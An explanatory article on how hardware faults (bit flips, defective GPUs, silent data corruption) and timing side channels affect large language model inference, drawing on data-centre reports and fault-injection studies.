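# Hardware Faults, Timing Channels and Whether AI Model Outputs Can Be Trusted

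## How a model computes an answer and where hardware can interfere

A large language model is a program that continues a text. Its output depends on its weights, billions of numbers that developers set during training and then leave fixed. Inference means running the trained model on an input to produce an output. Almost all inference runs on graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar chips in data centres, where one server usually handles requests from many customers at once.

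Most users assume the hardware works correctly, and it usually does. But chips sometimes multiply incorrectly, memory sometimes corrupts a bit, and a server shared by several customers can leak information about one to another. The evidence comes from companies that run very large numbers of chips, researchers who deliberately corrupt computations to study the effects, and security researchers who attack shared machines. Their findings are easier to understand if you know the path a single request takes.

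### The path of a request

A model with eight billion weights, which is small by current standards, takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. The H100, a data-centre GPU that NVIDIA presented in 2022, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it can hold the model with plenty of room for other data. The server loads the weights into GPU memory once and uses the same copy for every request until someone restarts or replaces the model. If a bit in one weight flips, from 0 to 1 or the reverse, every later answer uses the altered weight. The main protection is error-correcting code (ECC), extra stored bits that let memory correct small errors and detect some larger ones.

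*Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) describes how a server processes a question. The CPU, the server's ordinary processor, splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number. This takes very little computing, but a wrong number here would change the question the model receives. The tokens then go to the GPU, which processes them all together in a stage called prefill.

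Prefill consists mostly of matrix multiplication. The model is a stack of layers, and in each layer the GPU multiplies lists of numbers that represent the tokens by large tables of weights. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) counts six matrix multiplications in the attention part of a layer, which relates tokens to one another, and two main ones in the rest. As a rule of thumb, each token requires one multiplication and one addition per weight, or about 16 billion operations in this example. ECC on the memory does not detect or correct a wrong product. The GPU adds that product to thousands of others, and the error may have no noticeable effect on the sum or may be large enough to dominate it.

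During prefill each layer also computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. When the model later works on another token, it computes a query q and collects information from the earlier tokens as the sum

Σ aᵢ vᵢ, with aᵢ proportional to exp(q·kᵢ / √d),

where kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of token i, d is the length of a key, and the shares aᵢ add up to one. An error in a value goes straight into this sum. An error in a key changes how much each earlier token contributes. Since the keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same for the rest of the answer, the server keeps them in GPU memory instead of computing them again. This store is the KV cache, and it has the same ECC protection as the weights, where the operator has switched ECC on.

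vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, also reuses the KV cache between requests. Many prompts begin with identical text, for instance a company's standing instructions to its chatbot. With prefix caching, vLLM computes the KV cache for that opening once, typically in blocks of 16 tokens, and lets every later request with the same opening read the same physical copy. By default the sharing extends across customers. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, point out that vLLM does not check these blocks for damage. It finds a block through a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the tokens. A matching hash shows that the text is the same. It gives no assurance that the numbers in the block are still those the GPU first computed, and a popular block can stay in memory indefinitely.

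KV caches are also starting to move off the GPU. NVIDIA describes its newer Rubin platform as having a layer of flash storage, shared by a group of machines, that holds KV caches and sends them back to the GPUs on demand. This avoids a great deal of recomputation, but the numbers pass through more hardware after a GPU computes them and before a model uses them.

At the end of prefill, the model has a score for every token in its vocabulary, and software uses these scores to pick the next token. It can take the highest-scoring token (greedy decoding) or draw one at random with probabilities computed from the scores. Under greedy decoding, an error changes the chosen token only if it changes which token scores highest, so small errors matter when the top scores are nearly equal. Reduced numerical precision has the same kind of effect even without a hardware fault. *Demystifying Numerical Instability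 in LLM Inference* (2026) traces a substantial portion of the resulting answer changes to questions on which the model's written reasoning went back and forth between options.

The decode stage generates the rest of the answer in a loop, one token at a time. At each step, the newest token goes back into the model, and the GPU reads the weights and the KV cache again to compute the next set of scores. When the loop ends, the CPU turns the tokens back into text. If a momentary fault changes one token, the model continues from the wrong token for the rest of the answer, even though the hardware is working correctly again.

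Huang and colleagues separate faults in computation from faults in memory because a computation fault affects one pass through the model, while a memory fault that alters a weight affects every later pass too. A computation fault has no further effect if it leaves the chosen token and the KV cache unchanged.

Large models do not fit on one GPU, so intermediate results travel between chips. NVIDIA's NVLink detects errors in this traffic and resends damaged packets. Servers also process requests from many customers together in a batch, because fetching 16 gigabytes of weights for a single user's next token wastes most of the chip's capacity for arithmetic. Batching makes a server much cheaper to run, but it also makes the response time for one customer's request depend on the load from others. The load also slightly affects rounding, since GPU programs may add up the same numbers differently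 at different batch sizes (tianpan.co, *When the Hardware Lies*, 2026).

### What error-correcting code covers

When a chip writes a block of data to memory, it computes a few check bits from the data and stores them alongside. When it reads the block, it recomputes the check bits and compares them with the stored ones. The usual scheme, single-error correction and double-error detection (SECDED), repairs one flipped bit per block and detects two, but cannot locate them. Three or more flips can defeat it because they may produce the same check-bit mismatch as a single flip elsewhere. The circuit then changes a correct bit and passes on the wrong data as if it were correct.

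The check bits take up little space. NVIDIA workstation GPUs with GDDR6 memory store two bytes of ECC for every 32 bytes of data, according to earlier analysis that *GPUThor* (2026) cites. But Yamamoto and Matsuura note that cards with GDDR memory commonly leave ECC off by default and let customers of a shared machine switch it off. This is one reason Rowhammer, in which repeated access to one row of memory flips bits in nearby rows, matters for GPUs.

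When ECC detects an error it cannot repair, a request or job usually fails without returning a wrong answer. NVIDIA lists several responses for its recent data-centre chips, including containing the error and taking damaged memory out of use. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) describes how containment on the A100 and H100 ends the process that was using the faulty address, and the GPU marks that address as unusable without needing a restart. The workstation GPUs in *GPUThor* instead abort everything that is running and stay unusable until a reset, which also replaces the damaged row of memory with a spare. After nine such errors in one bank of memory, or 512 on the whole GPU, the card qualifies for return to the manufacturer.

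The H100 white paper lists the parts of the chip that ECC covers: main memory, the L2 cache, and the L1 caches and register files inside the processing cores. These parts all store numbers. The list does not include the multipliers and adders, which compute new numbers, because ECC only checks whether a stored number has changed since it was written. Suppose a multiplier receives 3 and 4 and returns 13. The chip computes check bits for 13 and stores both. Every later check passes because the stored number matches what the chip wrote. Catching the mistake would require a separate check of the multiplication, whose correct answer is 12.

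A chip can get arithmetic wrong even when its ECC is working, as Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) show in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*. Working mostly at NVIDIA, they simulated a data-centre GPU down to its logic gates, with ECC on the caches and memory, and forced single points in the logic to stay at 0 or at 1. Among the runs in which the fault had a visible effect, about 25,000 ended with wrong results and no error signal, and about 28,000 ended with a detected error or a hang. The researchers used small test programs and chose which faults to simulate, so these counts don't indicate how often real chips fail.

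Observations from real machines agree. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 defective GPUs from the training clusters of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. The errors did not come from memory, and the chips' ECC error counts did not correlate with the wrong arithmetic, so an operator watching only those counts would have found nothing wrong. These GPUs were training models, but inference runs on the same kinds of chip and relies on the same matrix multiplications.

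### What one flipped bit does to a number

How much a flipped bit matters depends on which bit it is, and on how the chip encodes numbers. Language models mostly use two 16-bit formats, float16 and bfloat16. Both work like scientific notation in base two. One bit holds the sign s, some bits hold an exponent e, and the remaining n bits hold a fraction f. Apart from a few reserved patterns, the number is

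(−1)^s × 2^(e − b) × (1 + f/2^n),

where b is a fixed offset that makes room for negative exponents. Float16 has 5 exponent bits, 10 fraction bits and an offset of 15. Bfloat16 has 8 exponent bits, 7 fraction bits and an offset of 127. It covers a far wider range of sizes and pays for it with coarser steps.

The number 0.5 is 2^−1. In float16 its exponent field contains 14 (01110 in binary), because 14 − 15 = −1. If the top bit of that field flips, the field becomes 11110, or 30, and the number becomes 2^15, or 32,768. In bfloat16 the field contains 126 (01111110 in binary). The same flip turns it into 11111110, or 254, and the number becomes 2^127, about 1.7 × 10^38. A flip in the lowest fraction bit only changes 0.5 to about 0.5005 in float16 and 0.5039 in bfloat16.

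| Bit that flips | 0.5 in float16 becomes | 0.5 in bfloat16 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.5005 | 0.5039 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 | 1 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 0.00195 | 2.7 × 10^−20 |
| Highest exponent bit | 32,768 | 1.7 × 10^38 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 | −0.5 |

A bit flip can change a number more in bfloat16 than in float16. A flip in the lowest fraction bit changes the number by 0.8 per cent in bfloat16, against 0.1 per cent in float16, and a flip in the top exponent bit multiplies it by 2^128 instead of 2^16. In their tests, Huang and colleagues found that models recovered less well from bit flips in bfloat16 than in float16, and they attribute this to bfloat16's larger exponent field.

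The effect of flipping the top exponent bit also depends on the starting value. For numbers from 1 up to 2, the flip fills the exponent field with ones, which both formats reserve for infinity and NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined operation). From 2 upwards, the top bit is already 1, so the flip makes the number tiny. The flip therefore produces a huge finite number only if the starting value is smaller than 1, as most weights in a typical model are.

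Flips in the low fraction bits are hard to notice because they look like rounding errors. Bfloat16 has only 128 values between 0.5 and 1, so rounding a correct result to the nearest one can move it by almost 0.002. The 0.0039 change from the flipped bit is only about twice that. A software check for infinities or absurdly large values will miss it, and a check for exact agreement can raise alarms over healthy chips that added the same numbers in a different order.

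### Passing faults, lasting defects and leaks

Hardware engineers distinguish the cause of an error from its outcome. One cause is a transient fault, a one-off event such as a stray high-energy particle flipping a bit, which leaves no lasting damage. Another is a defective device, which has a permanent flaw and repeatedly computes wrong results, though often only on certain data. One of the ByteDance GPUs made mistakes when it multiplied matrices of ordinary 32-bit numbers on its general-purpose cores. It gave correct results in the five other combinations of core and number format that Zheng and colleagues tried, so a short health check using only those combinations would have missed the defect.

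Tung and colleagues classify the outcomes of faults using the scheme of the Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware. A benign fault leaves the output unchanged. The hardware may correct other faults, or detect them without being able to repair the result. In the remaining cases the program's output is wrong and the hardware gives no error signal, which is called silent data corruption (SDC). SDC can result from a transient fault or a defective device. If a particle caused the error, running the request again will almost certainly give the right result. A defective chip may repeat the error on the second run, or may give the right result and so appear healthy. Lei and colleagues found that faulty GPUs did not fail every time, even on an identical workload.

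Sources define "transient" faults differently. In a 2025 account of its data centres, Meta uses the term for any fault that comes and goes with conditions, including a device overheating under load. Under the narrower definition, some of those devices are defective. Figures for "transient errors" from different companies may therefore not be directly comparable.

Hardware can also leak information while computing everything correctly. A side channel is a by-product of computation, such as the time it takes, that reveals information. Prefix caching could create one, because a prompt whose opening is already in the KV cache skips part of the prefill and can get its first token sooner. Other leaks involve microarchitectural state, which is the contents of caches, buffers and other internal parts of a chip that programs cannot normally read. A program may still infer something about that state.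 For example, if its own data takes longer to arrive than usual, another program may have pushed that data out of a shared cache.

The opportunities for this depend on how much hardware customers share. On an H100, all applications can access the main memory and the L2 cache. NVIDIA offers a way to divide the chip into as many as seven instances, each with its own portion of the L2 cache and its own paths to memory. The H100 also supports confidential computing, a mode meant to keep even the machine's owner from reading or changing a customer's code and data. This mode relies on attestation, in which the customer receives a record that the hardware produces and signs, showing which code and configuration it has loaded. The customer compares this record with reference values before sending anything.

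### Correct, repeatable, private

These failures raise three questions that are easily confused. The first is integrity, or whether the hardware carried out the stated computation correctly. A provider that secretly ran a smaller model than it advertised would fail this test even if its chips worked perfectly, because it did not run the stated computation. The second is reproducibility, or whether the same request would produce the same output again. The third is confidentiality, or whether anyone else learned about the request or the answer.

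Answering one of these questions settles little about the others. A defective multiplier that always makes the same mistake on the same numbers gives a reproducible wrong result. Two healthy servers with different batches may round differently and then output different words. A timing leak can reveal what a customer asked even when every bit of the answer is correct. Each protection is similarly limited. Attestation can show that a GPU started with genuine firmware in a known configuration, but a chip with a worn-out adder can also load genuine firmware. When NVIDIA writes that confidential computing protects the "integrity" of data and code, it means that no unauthorised party can alter them, which does not guarantee correct arithmetic.

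None of the three questions is about whether the model's answer is true. Huang and colleagues tested three small open models from 2023 and 2024 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. The models averaged 62.78 per cent correct without any fault and 60.35 per cent with a single bit flip in the arithmetic behind the first token of each answer. The faults lowered accuracy by between two and three percentage points, but the models got about 37 per cent of the questions wrong even when the hardware worked correctly. Newer models do better on such questions, but a chip that multiplies perfectly still reproduces the mistakes that training put into the weights.

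## Observations from data centres: how often chips compute wrongly

For years, research on silent data corruption concentrated on transient faults, especially bit flips from radiation. Two reports in 2021 showed that large operators also had processors with lasting defects. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild et al., 2021), a paper from Google, described "mercurial" CPU cores, which had passed the manufacturer's tests but sometimes computed wrongly in service, with no other symptom. The errors could come from one part of a core, so a small change to a program could make its results much more or less reliable.

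Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues (2021), in *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale*, reported the same problem at Facebook, now Meta. They had tested hundreds of thousands of machines and found hundreds of CPUs that silently miscalculated. One of these CPUs was causing files to disappear. A program that decompressed stored files first computed each file's size and skipped any file of size zero. The faulty CPU sometimes computed a size of zero for files that had contents, so those files never reached the database. The machine's logs showed nothing unusual. After a long search, the engineers found that core 59 of this CPU returned 0 instead of 156 for the whole-number part of 1.1^53, though it correctly returned 142 for 1.1^52.

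Both reports concerned CPUs. Operators have since found the same kind of defect in GPUs and other AI accelerators.

### The share of defective chips

Meta reported in 2025 that silent data corruption occurs at a rate of about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for the radiation errors that engineers used to plan for. SIGARCH, the Association for Computing Machinery's computer architecture group, also gives a figure of about one in a thousand for CPUs at Meta, Google and Alibaba.

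Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, estimate that Google replaces about 5,000 chips per million over their lifetime because of manufacturing defects that the vendors' tests missed. The industry expects 100 to 500. About 1,000 chips per million corrupt data silently. Across 11 computing platforms, this figure ranged from 318 to 1,857, with no clear improvement in newer generations, though the platforms are hard to compare because older ones have had more years to fail. The researchers treat these numbers as lower bounds because more thorough testing has repeatedly found more defective chips.

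These are lifetime figures. The share of defective chips in use on any given day is smaller, because operators remove the ones they find. But they find most of them only after the chips have gone into service. On one platform that Google uses in large numbers, tests run after installation but before the machines did any real work caught only 12 per cent of the defective machines.

A defective chip still computes correctly most of the time. The Google researchers added checks to thousands of training jobs on accelerators they knew were defective. The median rate was 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checked running time, or about one every 1,100 hours (six or seven weeks). Defective CPUs had a similar rate in tests, at 820,000 per billion hours. Radiation would cause far fewer errors in one chip, but a user of a defective chip could still easily go a month without seeing an error.

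### What training runs reveal

Most of the other counts come from training, where thousands of chips work on one model and combine their results after every step. Engineers watch the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training text. A sudden spike in the loss, or a NaN ("not a number"), means that something has gone wrong, although the cause may be software.

Google expected silent corruption to affect the training of its first Gemini models every week or two, according to *Gemini* (2023). *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that the training system for a later model repeated any step with suspicious measurements. About 0.25 per cent of steps were repeated, and 6 per cent of these repeats exposed hardware corruption, so corruption was found in about one step in 6,700. Each step used several groups of 8,960 chips.

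Silent corruption interrupted Meta's training of Llama 3 six times in 54 days, according to figures cited in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025). The job used 16,000 GPUs, so the rate was one interruption per 3.5 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour). *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports on a newer job that used about 32,000 GPUs, and attributes 37 interruptions, or 5.5 per cent of the total, to numerical errors and silent corruption. All 37 came from seven machines. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion jumped by more than ten million.

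Counting interruptions captures only the errors that somebody noticed. Lei and colleagues got a more complete count at ByteDance by checking the arithmetic during training. In 35 million GPU-hours they found 18 incidents on 13 GPUs, or one per 1.9 million GPU-hours. Only three had caused a visible training failure. This count is still incomplete, because they checked only a sample of some operations, and other tests found one more faulty GPU.

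The largest of these jobs ran on around 10,000 GPUs. If all the jobs drew on the same 10,000, the 13 faulty GPUs would be a rate of 1.3 per thousand, close to the figures from Meta and Google. These GPUs had already passed strict stress tests. Incidents fell from 13 in the first half of the period to 5 in the second as ByteDance removed the faulty GPUs.

All 18 incidents came from lasting defects, since the errors recurred on the same devices. One faulty GPU passed every test after a reboot, and its errors came back a month later. Most of the faults that Lei and colleagues analysed were in arithmetic. One was in memory, where ECC did not catch a single flipped bit in a stored number.

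### Twenty-three defective GPUs at ByteDance

Zheng and colleagues studied individual devices in the most detail. Of the 23 defective GPUs they examined, 13 had disrupted training jobs and 10 had failed tests based on real training workloads.

The symptoms often looked like software bugs. In one job, a GPU miscounted how many tokens were going to each part of the model, and the program crashed several operations later with an error about mismatched sizes. In another case, engineers started ten runs from the same saved state. Six developed spikes in the loss, often at different steps, while others ran normally.

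About 25 per cent of the defects were found in testing before deployment, 25 per cent in the first two months of service, 10 per cent within six months and 40 per cent around a year after deployment. Once a GPU started making errors, it usually made more over time. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the chips were wearing out. The manufacturer's analysis suggests that long, heavy use changes the electrical resistance of the circuits.

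Mitra and colleagues instead attribute late failures to weak spots from manufacturing that give way early in a chip's life, well before ordinary ageing should matter. It is hard to tell from the dates alone which explanation is right, because a chip may make errors long before anyone detects one. Under either explanation, a chip that passes its acceptance test can become faulty later.

A GPU runs a model as a series of small programs called kernels. On four of the 23 GPUs, the first wrong result appeared in ordinary matrix multiplication. On another four it appeared in a kernel for mixture-of-experts layers, which send each token through only some of the model's weights, and on three it appeared in attention. On the other 12 GPUs, the first wrong results were spread over six more kernels, including ones that normalise or average numbers.

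Zheng and colleagues retested matrix multiplication in different number formats on the four GPUs that had got it wrong. Three made errors in 32-bit arithmetic and three in 64-bit arithmetic on the general-purpose cores. The researchers suspect that these circuits fail more often because they are larger and more complex. Two of the four also made errors in two formats on their tensor cores, the units built for matrix multiplication. None of the four made errors in bfloat16 or float16, the usual formats for language models.

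Four chips is a very small sample, so that result offers only limited reassurance about inference. Lei and colleagues traced one of their faults to a matrix unit multiplying bfloat16 numbers. The errors in a large output formed a regular pattern, mostly in runs of four neighbouring numbers, and all came from one execution unit on the chip. The general-purpose cores in the same unit gave correct results for the same inputs.

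Errors also depended on the input numbers. Zheng and colleagues varied the size of these numbers on three defective GPUs. In 32-bit arithmetic, two GPUs gave wrong results across the whole range, and the third did so only within certain bands. In 64-bit arithmetic, one GPU got every multiplication wrong and took 50 times as long as normal, while another had an error rate below 1 per cent.

The size of the errors varied just as much. One GPU's wrong results were off by less than 0.001, which later operations can easily absorb, while another's were off by on the order of 10,000. Even one multiplication on one chip can go wrong in several ways. Lei and colleagues repeated the same multiplication 920,000 times on a faulty GPU. The correct result was about −8.6 × 10^20, but the GPU occasionally returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity.

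Zheng and colleagues found no difference between defective and healthy GPUs in temperature, clock speed, performance counters or status registers, just as they found none in ECC counts. An operator therefore can't expect to find a defective GPU by looking for one that runs hot. But Mitra and colleagues write that a change in temperature, voltage or clock frequency may cause a defective chip to make an error on one run and not on the next.

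To measure how often each GPU failed, Zheng and colleagues repeated the exact workload in which a problem had first been detected. Some GPUs produced a wrong result every time, while the lowest failure rate was 10^−6 per cent, or one repetition in 100 million. A short test would almost certainly miss a fault that rare.

### Defective machines at Amazon

Ma and colleagues, most of them at Amazon Web Services, paired each of 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's checks for silent corruption with a healthy machine, and trained the same model on both. They used software that made healthy machines produce identical results. After every attention block and every feed-forward block (the other main part of a layer), they compared the two outputs and replaced the defective machine's output with the healthy machine's. This kept errors from building up, so they could measure each block separately.

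Training has a forward pass, in which the model computes its predictions, and a backward pass, which computes how to adjust the weights. Inference uses only the forward pass, so the forward-pass results are the most useful here. Nine of the 15 machines made errors in the forward pass. Three made errors only in the backward pass, and three made none in this experiment, though they had failed the provider's checks.

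The table shows the forward-pass results for attention. The last column gives the highest average error among the wrong numbers at any point in the run, as a multiple of the correct value.

| Machine | Wrong numbers per billion | Worst average error |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 28,900,000 | 318 times |
| 10 | 4,780,000 | 1,120 times |
| 1 | 15,500 | 99 times |
| 9 | 11,000 | 119 times |
| 7 | 2,130 | 43 times |
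| 4 | 3.8 | 3 times |
| 8 | 3.2 | 14 times |
| 6 | 1.7 | 1 time |
| 14 | 0.06 | 1.1 times |

The model had 16 layers, each with at least 4,096 attention outputs per token, for a total of at least 65,536 numbers per token. At these average rates, machine 11 would get about 1,900 of them wrong for every token, while machine 14 would make one error in about 235,000 tokens. The errors came in bursts, so fewer tokens would be affected than the averages suggest, but each affected token would contain more errors.

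The true error rates may be higher, because the comparisons slowed the machines down and they made fewer errors when less busy. Machine 14 hardly ever failed under these checks, but it made errors at every step in another experiment that interrupted it only once per step. Zheng and colleagues saw the same effect on two of their GPUs, where error rates fell under detailed monitoring.

Ma and colleagues also examined how the errors affected training. In a single step, the errors in the weight adjustments were at most 5.1 per cent of the size of the correct adjustments. When they let errors accumulate, the loss stayed nearly identical to that on the healthy machine, but the weights slowly drifted from the correct ones. A normal loss curve is therefore weak evidence that the hardware was working correctly.

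They then fine-tuned an existing model, Mistral 7B, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Most of the resulting models scored about as well as those from a healthy machine. Their answers to some questions differed, but no more often than when the training examples were reordered. In the one severe failure, on machine 6, the loss spiked near the end of training on CosmosQA, a reading test, and the finished model got every question wrong. Such a model would give useless answers even on a healthy inference server.

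### What carries over to inference

Inference uses the same kinds of chip as training, so the share of defective devices should be similar where operators screen them equally well. The chips may wear differently, though. Zheng and colleagues note that when chips fail depends on workload and cooling, and their GPUs had been training models under sustained heavy load. The Amazon results also suggest that some defective machines would be harmless in inference, at least for a while, because their errors appear only in the backward pass.

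The interruption rates from training don't carry over to inference, because they depend on engineers noticing that something is wrong. An inference server has no loss curve. It produces thousands of separate answers, and nobody has correct versions to compare them with. NaNs or strings of nonsense may attract attention, but a plausible wrong answer probably won't. Asking the same question again may not expose the error, because the second request may go to another server and most chatbots vary their answers anyway.

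An arithmetic error in training can enter the weights and affect everything that follows, while an error in inference usually affects only the answer in progress. The main danger in inference is that a defective chip can go on serving new users for months.

In its 2025 account, Meta writes that silent corruption in inference leads to wrong results for thousands of users, and that it can directly affect recommendations and language model outputs and bypass policies on privacy or integrity. Finding the faulty machine requires costly monitoring at each stage of the computation, and Meta cannot use the cluster in the meantime because the errors might recur. Small deviations are harder to detect than large ones and require extensive debugging, which Meta says involves hundreds of engineers.

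Meta does not say how many answers were wrong, and no operator appears to have published how often faulty chips cause wrong answers in production inference. Even with confirmed wrong answers, this rate would be hard to measure because software can produce the same symptoms. *Ekka* (2026) collected 90 silent errors from the public bug trackers of vLLM and a similar program, SGLang. These software bugs made the output wrong without raising an error, and a user could not have told their effects apart from those of a bad chip.

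### From defective chips to affected answers

No measured rate is available, and the share of defective chips can't be used in its place, as a short calculation shows.

Suppose that one device in 1,000 is defective and that defects are independent of one another. Each chip is sound with probability 0.999, so the chance that a group of n chips includes at least one defective chip is

1 − 0.999^n.

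This is 0.8 per cent for a model spread over 8 chips and 7 per cent for one spread over 72, the number of GPUs in some of NVIDIA's rack-sized machines. The table repeats the calculation for the lowest and highest rates that Mitra and colleagues found.

| Defective chips per million | Groups of 8 with a defective chip | Groups of 72 with a defective chip |
|---|---|---|
| 318 | 0.25% | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.8% | 7% |
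| 1,857 | 1.5% | 12.5% |

Defects may not be independent. If they cluster, for instance because one production batch was poor, fewer groups will contain bad chips, and the percentages will be lower for the same total number of defects. The calculation also counts every chip that is ever defective as defective and in use now, which makes the percentages too high for any given day.

Most answers from a group of chips that includes a defective one are still unaffected. The error occurs only when a request uses the faulty circuit, often with particular values, and even then it may not occur every time.

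A group of eight chips that answers ten requests per second answers 36,000 per hour. If one chip is defective and produces one wrong output in about 1,100 hours, the median rate in Google's checks of training jobs, the group will give about 40 million answers for each wrong output. Only 0.8 per cent of groups have a defective chip, so across all groups a hardware error would affect about one answer in five billion.

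If every defective chip instead failed on every request, like the worst of the ByteDance GPUs, each affected group would send out 36,000 affected answers an hour. Across all groups, 0.8 per cent of answers would be affected, or one in 125. The same number of defective chips could therefore produce rates that differ by a factor of about 40 million. The real rate for a fleet would depend mostly on its few worst chips and on how quickly the operator removes them.

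## Fault-injection experiments: what one wrong bit does to an answer

Operators know roughly how many of their chips are defective, but not how many answers those chips have corrupted. In fault-injection experiments, researchers deliberately change a value during a computation and compare the result with that of an undisturbed run. These experiments measure what an error does, not how often errors occur.

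### Three places to put the error

Researchers can inject an error into the model's numbers, a GPU instruction or the circuits of a simulated chip. Errors injected closer to the hardware are more realistic, but each run takes longer.

Software injection is the fastest method. Models usually run in a programming framework such as PyTorch, which passes data between operations as tensors, or large arrays of numbers. PyTorch lets users attach a small function, called a hook, to any operation. Huang and colleagues built their injection tool, LLMFI, from these hooks. A hook imitates a fault in computation by flipping a bit in an operation's output, and a fault in memory by flipping a bit in a weight just before the GPU uses it. The hooks slow a run by only 10 to 15 per cent. But they can alter only the model's own data, which is held in tensors, and can't reach the memory addresses and other working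 numbers that a GPU also computes.

Instruction-level injection does reach them. A GPU runs a model as a series of elementary instructions, which read their inputs from registers, which are small data stores inside the processing cores. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) extended a tool that interrupts a real GPU at a chosen instruction and flips a bit in one of that instruction's input registers. Summarising a single passage of text took trillions of instructions, so they tested each model on single questions or passages instead of whole test sets.

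Tung and colleagues used the slowest method, simulating permanent faults in a GPU's logic gates. Their 63 small programs, such as a series of additions or a matrix multiplication, took more than three million simulator hours, even though the simulated GPU had only two processing cores. Gate-level simulation gives the most realistic wrong numbers, but it is far too slow to run a whole language model, so it can't show how those numbers affect an answer.

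### One flipped bit in thirteen tests

Huang and colleagues used three main models: Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion weights), DeepSeek's 7B chat model (6.9 billion) and Google's Gemma 7B (8.5 billion). They gave each model 13 tests, of which nine were multiple choice and four required the model to write a mathematical solution or a program. In each run they flipped one bit at a random place in a random layer, and they repeated this ten times for every question. They always used greedy decoding so that random word choice could not hide the effect of a fault.

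They also split prefill into two stages. In the first, which they call the prefill stage, the model reads the prompt and fills the KV cache. In the second, the first-token stage, it processes only the last token of the prompt and produces the first token of the answer. The table shows the loss in accuracy for four of the tests, in percentage points, averaged over the three models.

| Fault and stage | ARC (school science) | BoolQ (yes or no) | GSM8K (arithmetic) | HumanEval (programming) |
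|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation, prefill | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 2.26 |
| Computation, first token | 2.90 | 4.25 | 1.25 | 3.95 |
| Computation, decode | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Memory, prefill | 1.38 | 1.67 | 1.93 | 4.21 |
| Memory, first token | 0.49 | 0.59 | 2.20 | 5.01 |
| Memory, decode | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 |

Averaged across the models, the largest loss was 4.25 points for multiple-choice answers (on BoolQ) and 5.01 points for written answers (on HumanEval). The largest losses for a single model were 4.65 points (Phi on BoolQ) and 5.31 points (Gemma on HumanEval). Without faults the models solved 42 per cent of the HumanEval problems, so a loss of five points means they solved about 12 per cent fewer problems.

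All these losses apply only to answers in which a fault occurred. A five-point loss means that about five fewer of every 100 answers with a flipped bit were correct. In the earlier example of a fleet whose defective chips each made one error in 1,100 hours, an error reached about one answer in five billion. If one in 20 of those answers became wrong as a result, hardware errors would make one answer in 100 billion wrong. This estimate does not apply to a chip that fails on every request, which would put far more than one error into each answer.

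The stage matters so much because the first token is the answer in a multiple-choice test. A computation fault in the first-token stage directly affects the numbers that determine that answer, while a fault in a later decode step comes too late to change it. Flipped weights do less harm in the first-token stage, and Huang and colleagues suggest this is because a damaged weight has little opportunity to affect the result over a single token.

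For written answers, memory faults were worse than computation faults, because the damaged weight stays in use for every later token. The small HumanEval losses from decode faults are probably underestimates, because the researchers picked the step for each fault at random from a run of up to 512 tokens, and many programs were much shorter than that.

Faults barely reduced accuracy on the two multilingual tests, but only because the models were already weak at them. On some of the rarer languages, their accuracy was close to random guessing, so it had little room to fall. DeepSeek's model also sometimes switched from English to Chinese after a fault.

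### Why most errors fade

Each token has a running list of numbers (3,072 in Phi), and the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer add their results to it. A fault inside one part therefore corrupts only what that part adds and leaves the contributions of earlier layers intact.

Before each part uses the list, it normalises it. A common method divides every number by the root mean square

r = √((x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²) / n),

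which is a measure of their typical size. Suppose that all 3,072 numbers have a size of about 1 and a fault changes one of them from 1 to 1.5. Then r rises from 1 to 1.0002. The other numbers hardly change, and the next matrix multiplication mixes the wrong one with 3,071 correct ones.

If the fault instead changes the same number to 32,768, r rises to about 591. Normalisation reduces the wrong number to about 55, but it also reduces the correct ones to about 0.002, so almost nothing except the error reaches the next operation. The numbers in real models vary more, but the example shows why normalisation can absorb a small error yet let a huge one ruin the answer.

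Huang and colleagues also credit the activation functions between the matrix multiplications. These functions map many inputs to nearly zero, and an error in such an input mostly disappears.

An error near the end of the model goes through fewer of these steps. When the researchers injected the same fault into each of Phi's 32 layers in turn, accuracy on ARC stayed between 81.26 and 82.21 per cent for the first 29 layers and fell to between 80.16 and 80.39 per cent for the last three. The difference is small, but the other two models showed the same pattern.

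The down-projection was the most fragile operation in the last layer. The feed-forward part of the layer first expands each token's list of numbers (from 3,072 to 16,384 in Phi), and the down-projection later compresses the result back to the original length. Faults there reduced accuracy on BoolQ to 76.78 per cent for Phi, 72.13 for DeepSeek and 74.58 for Gemma, a loss of 7 to 10 points. The expanding operation was the most robust. Huang and colleagues attribute this difference to the change in length, because expansion spreads an error over more numbers while compression concentrates it. Position may matter too. The down-projection is the last operation in its layer, so in the final layer an error in its output passes through almost nothing else before the model scores the next token.

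Chai and colleagues found that errors were most likely to change the answer when they appeared in the output layer, which turns the final list into scores for each token. In the smallest of their Qwen models, more than 18 per cent of the errors in this layer's output changed the answer, compared with about 3 to 6 per cent for attention and feed-forward operations and generally below 2 per cent for normalisation. The random faults in the LLMFI experiments did not cover the output layer.

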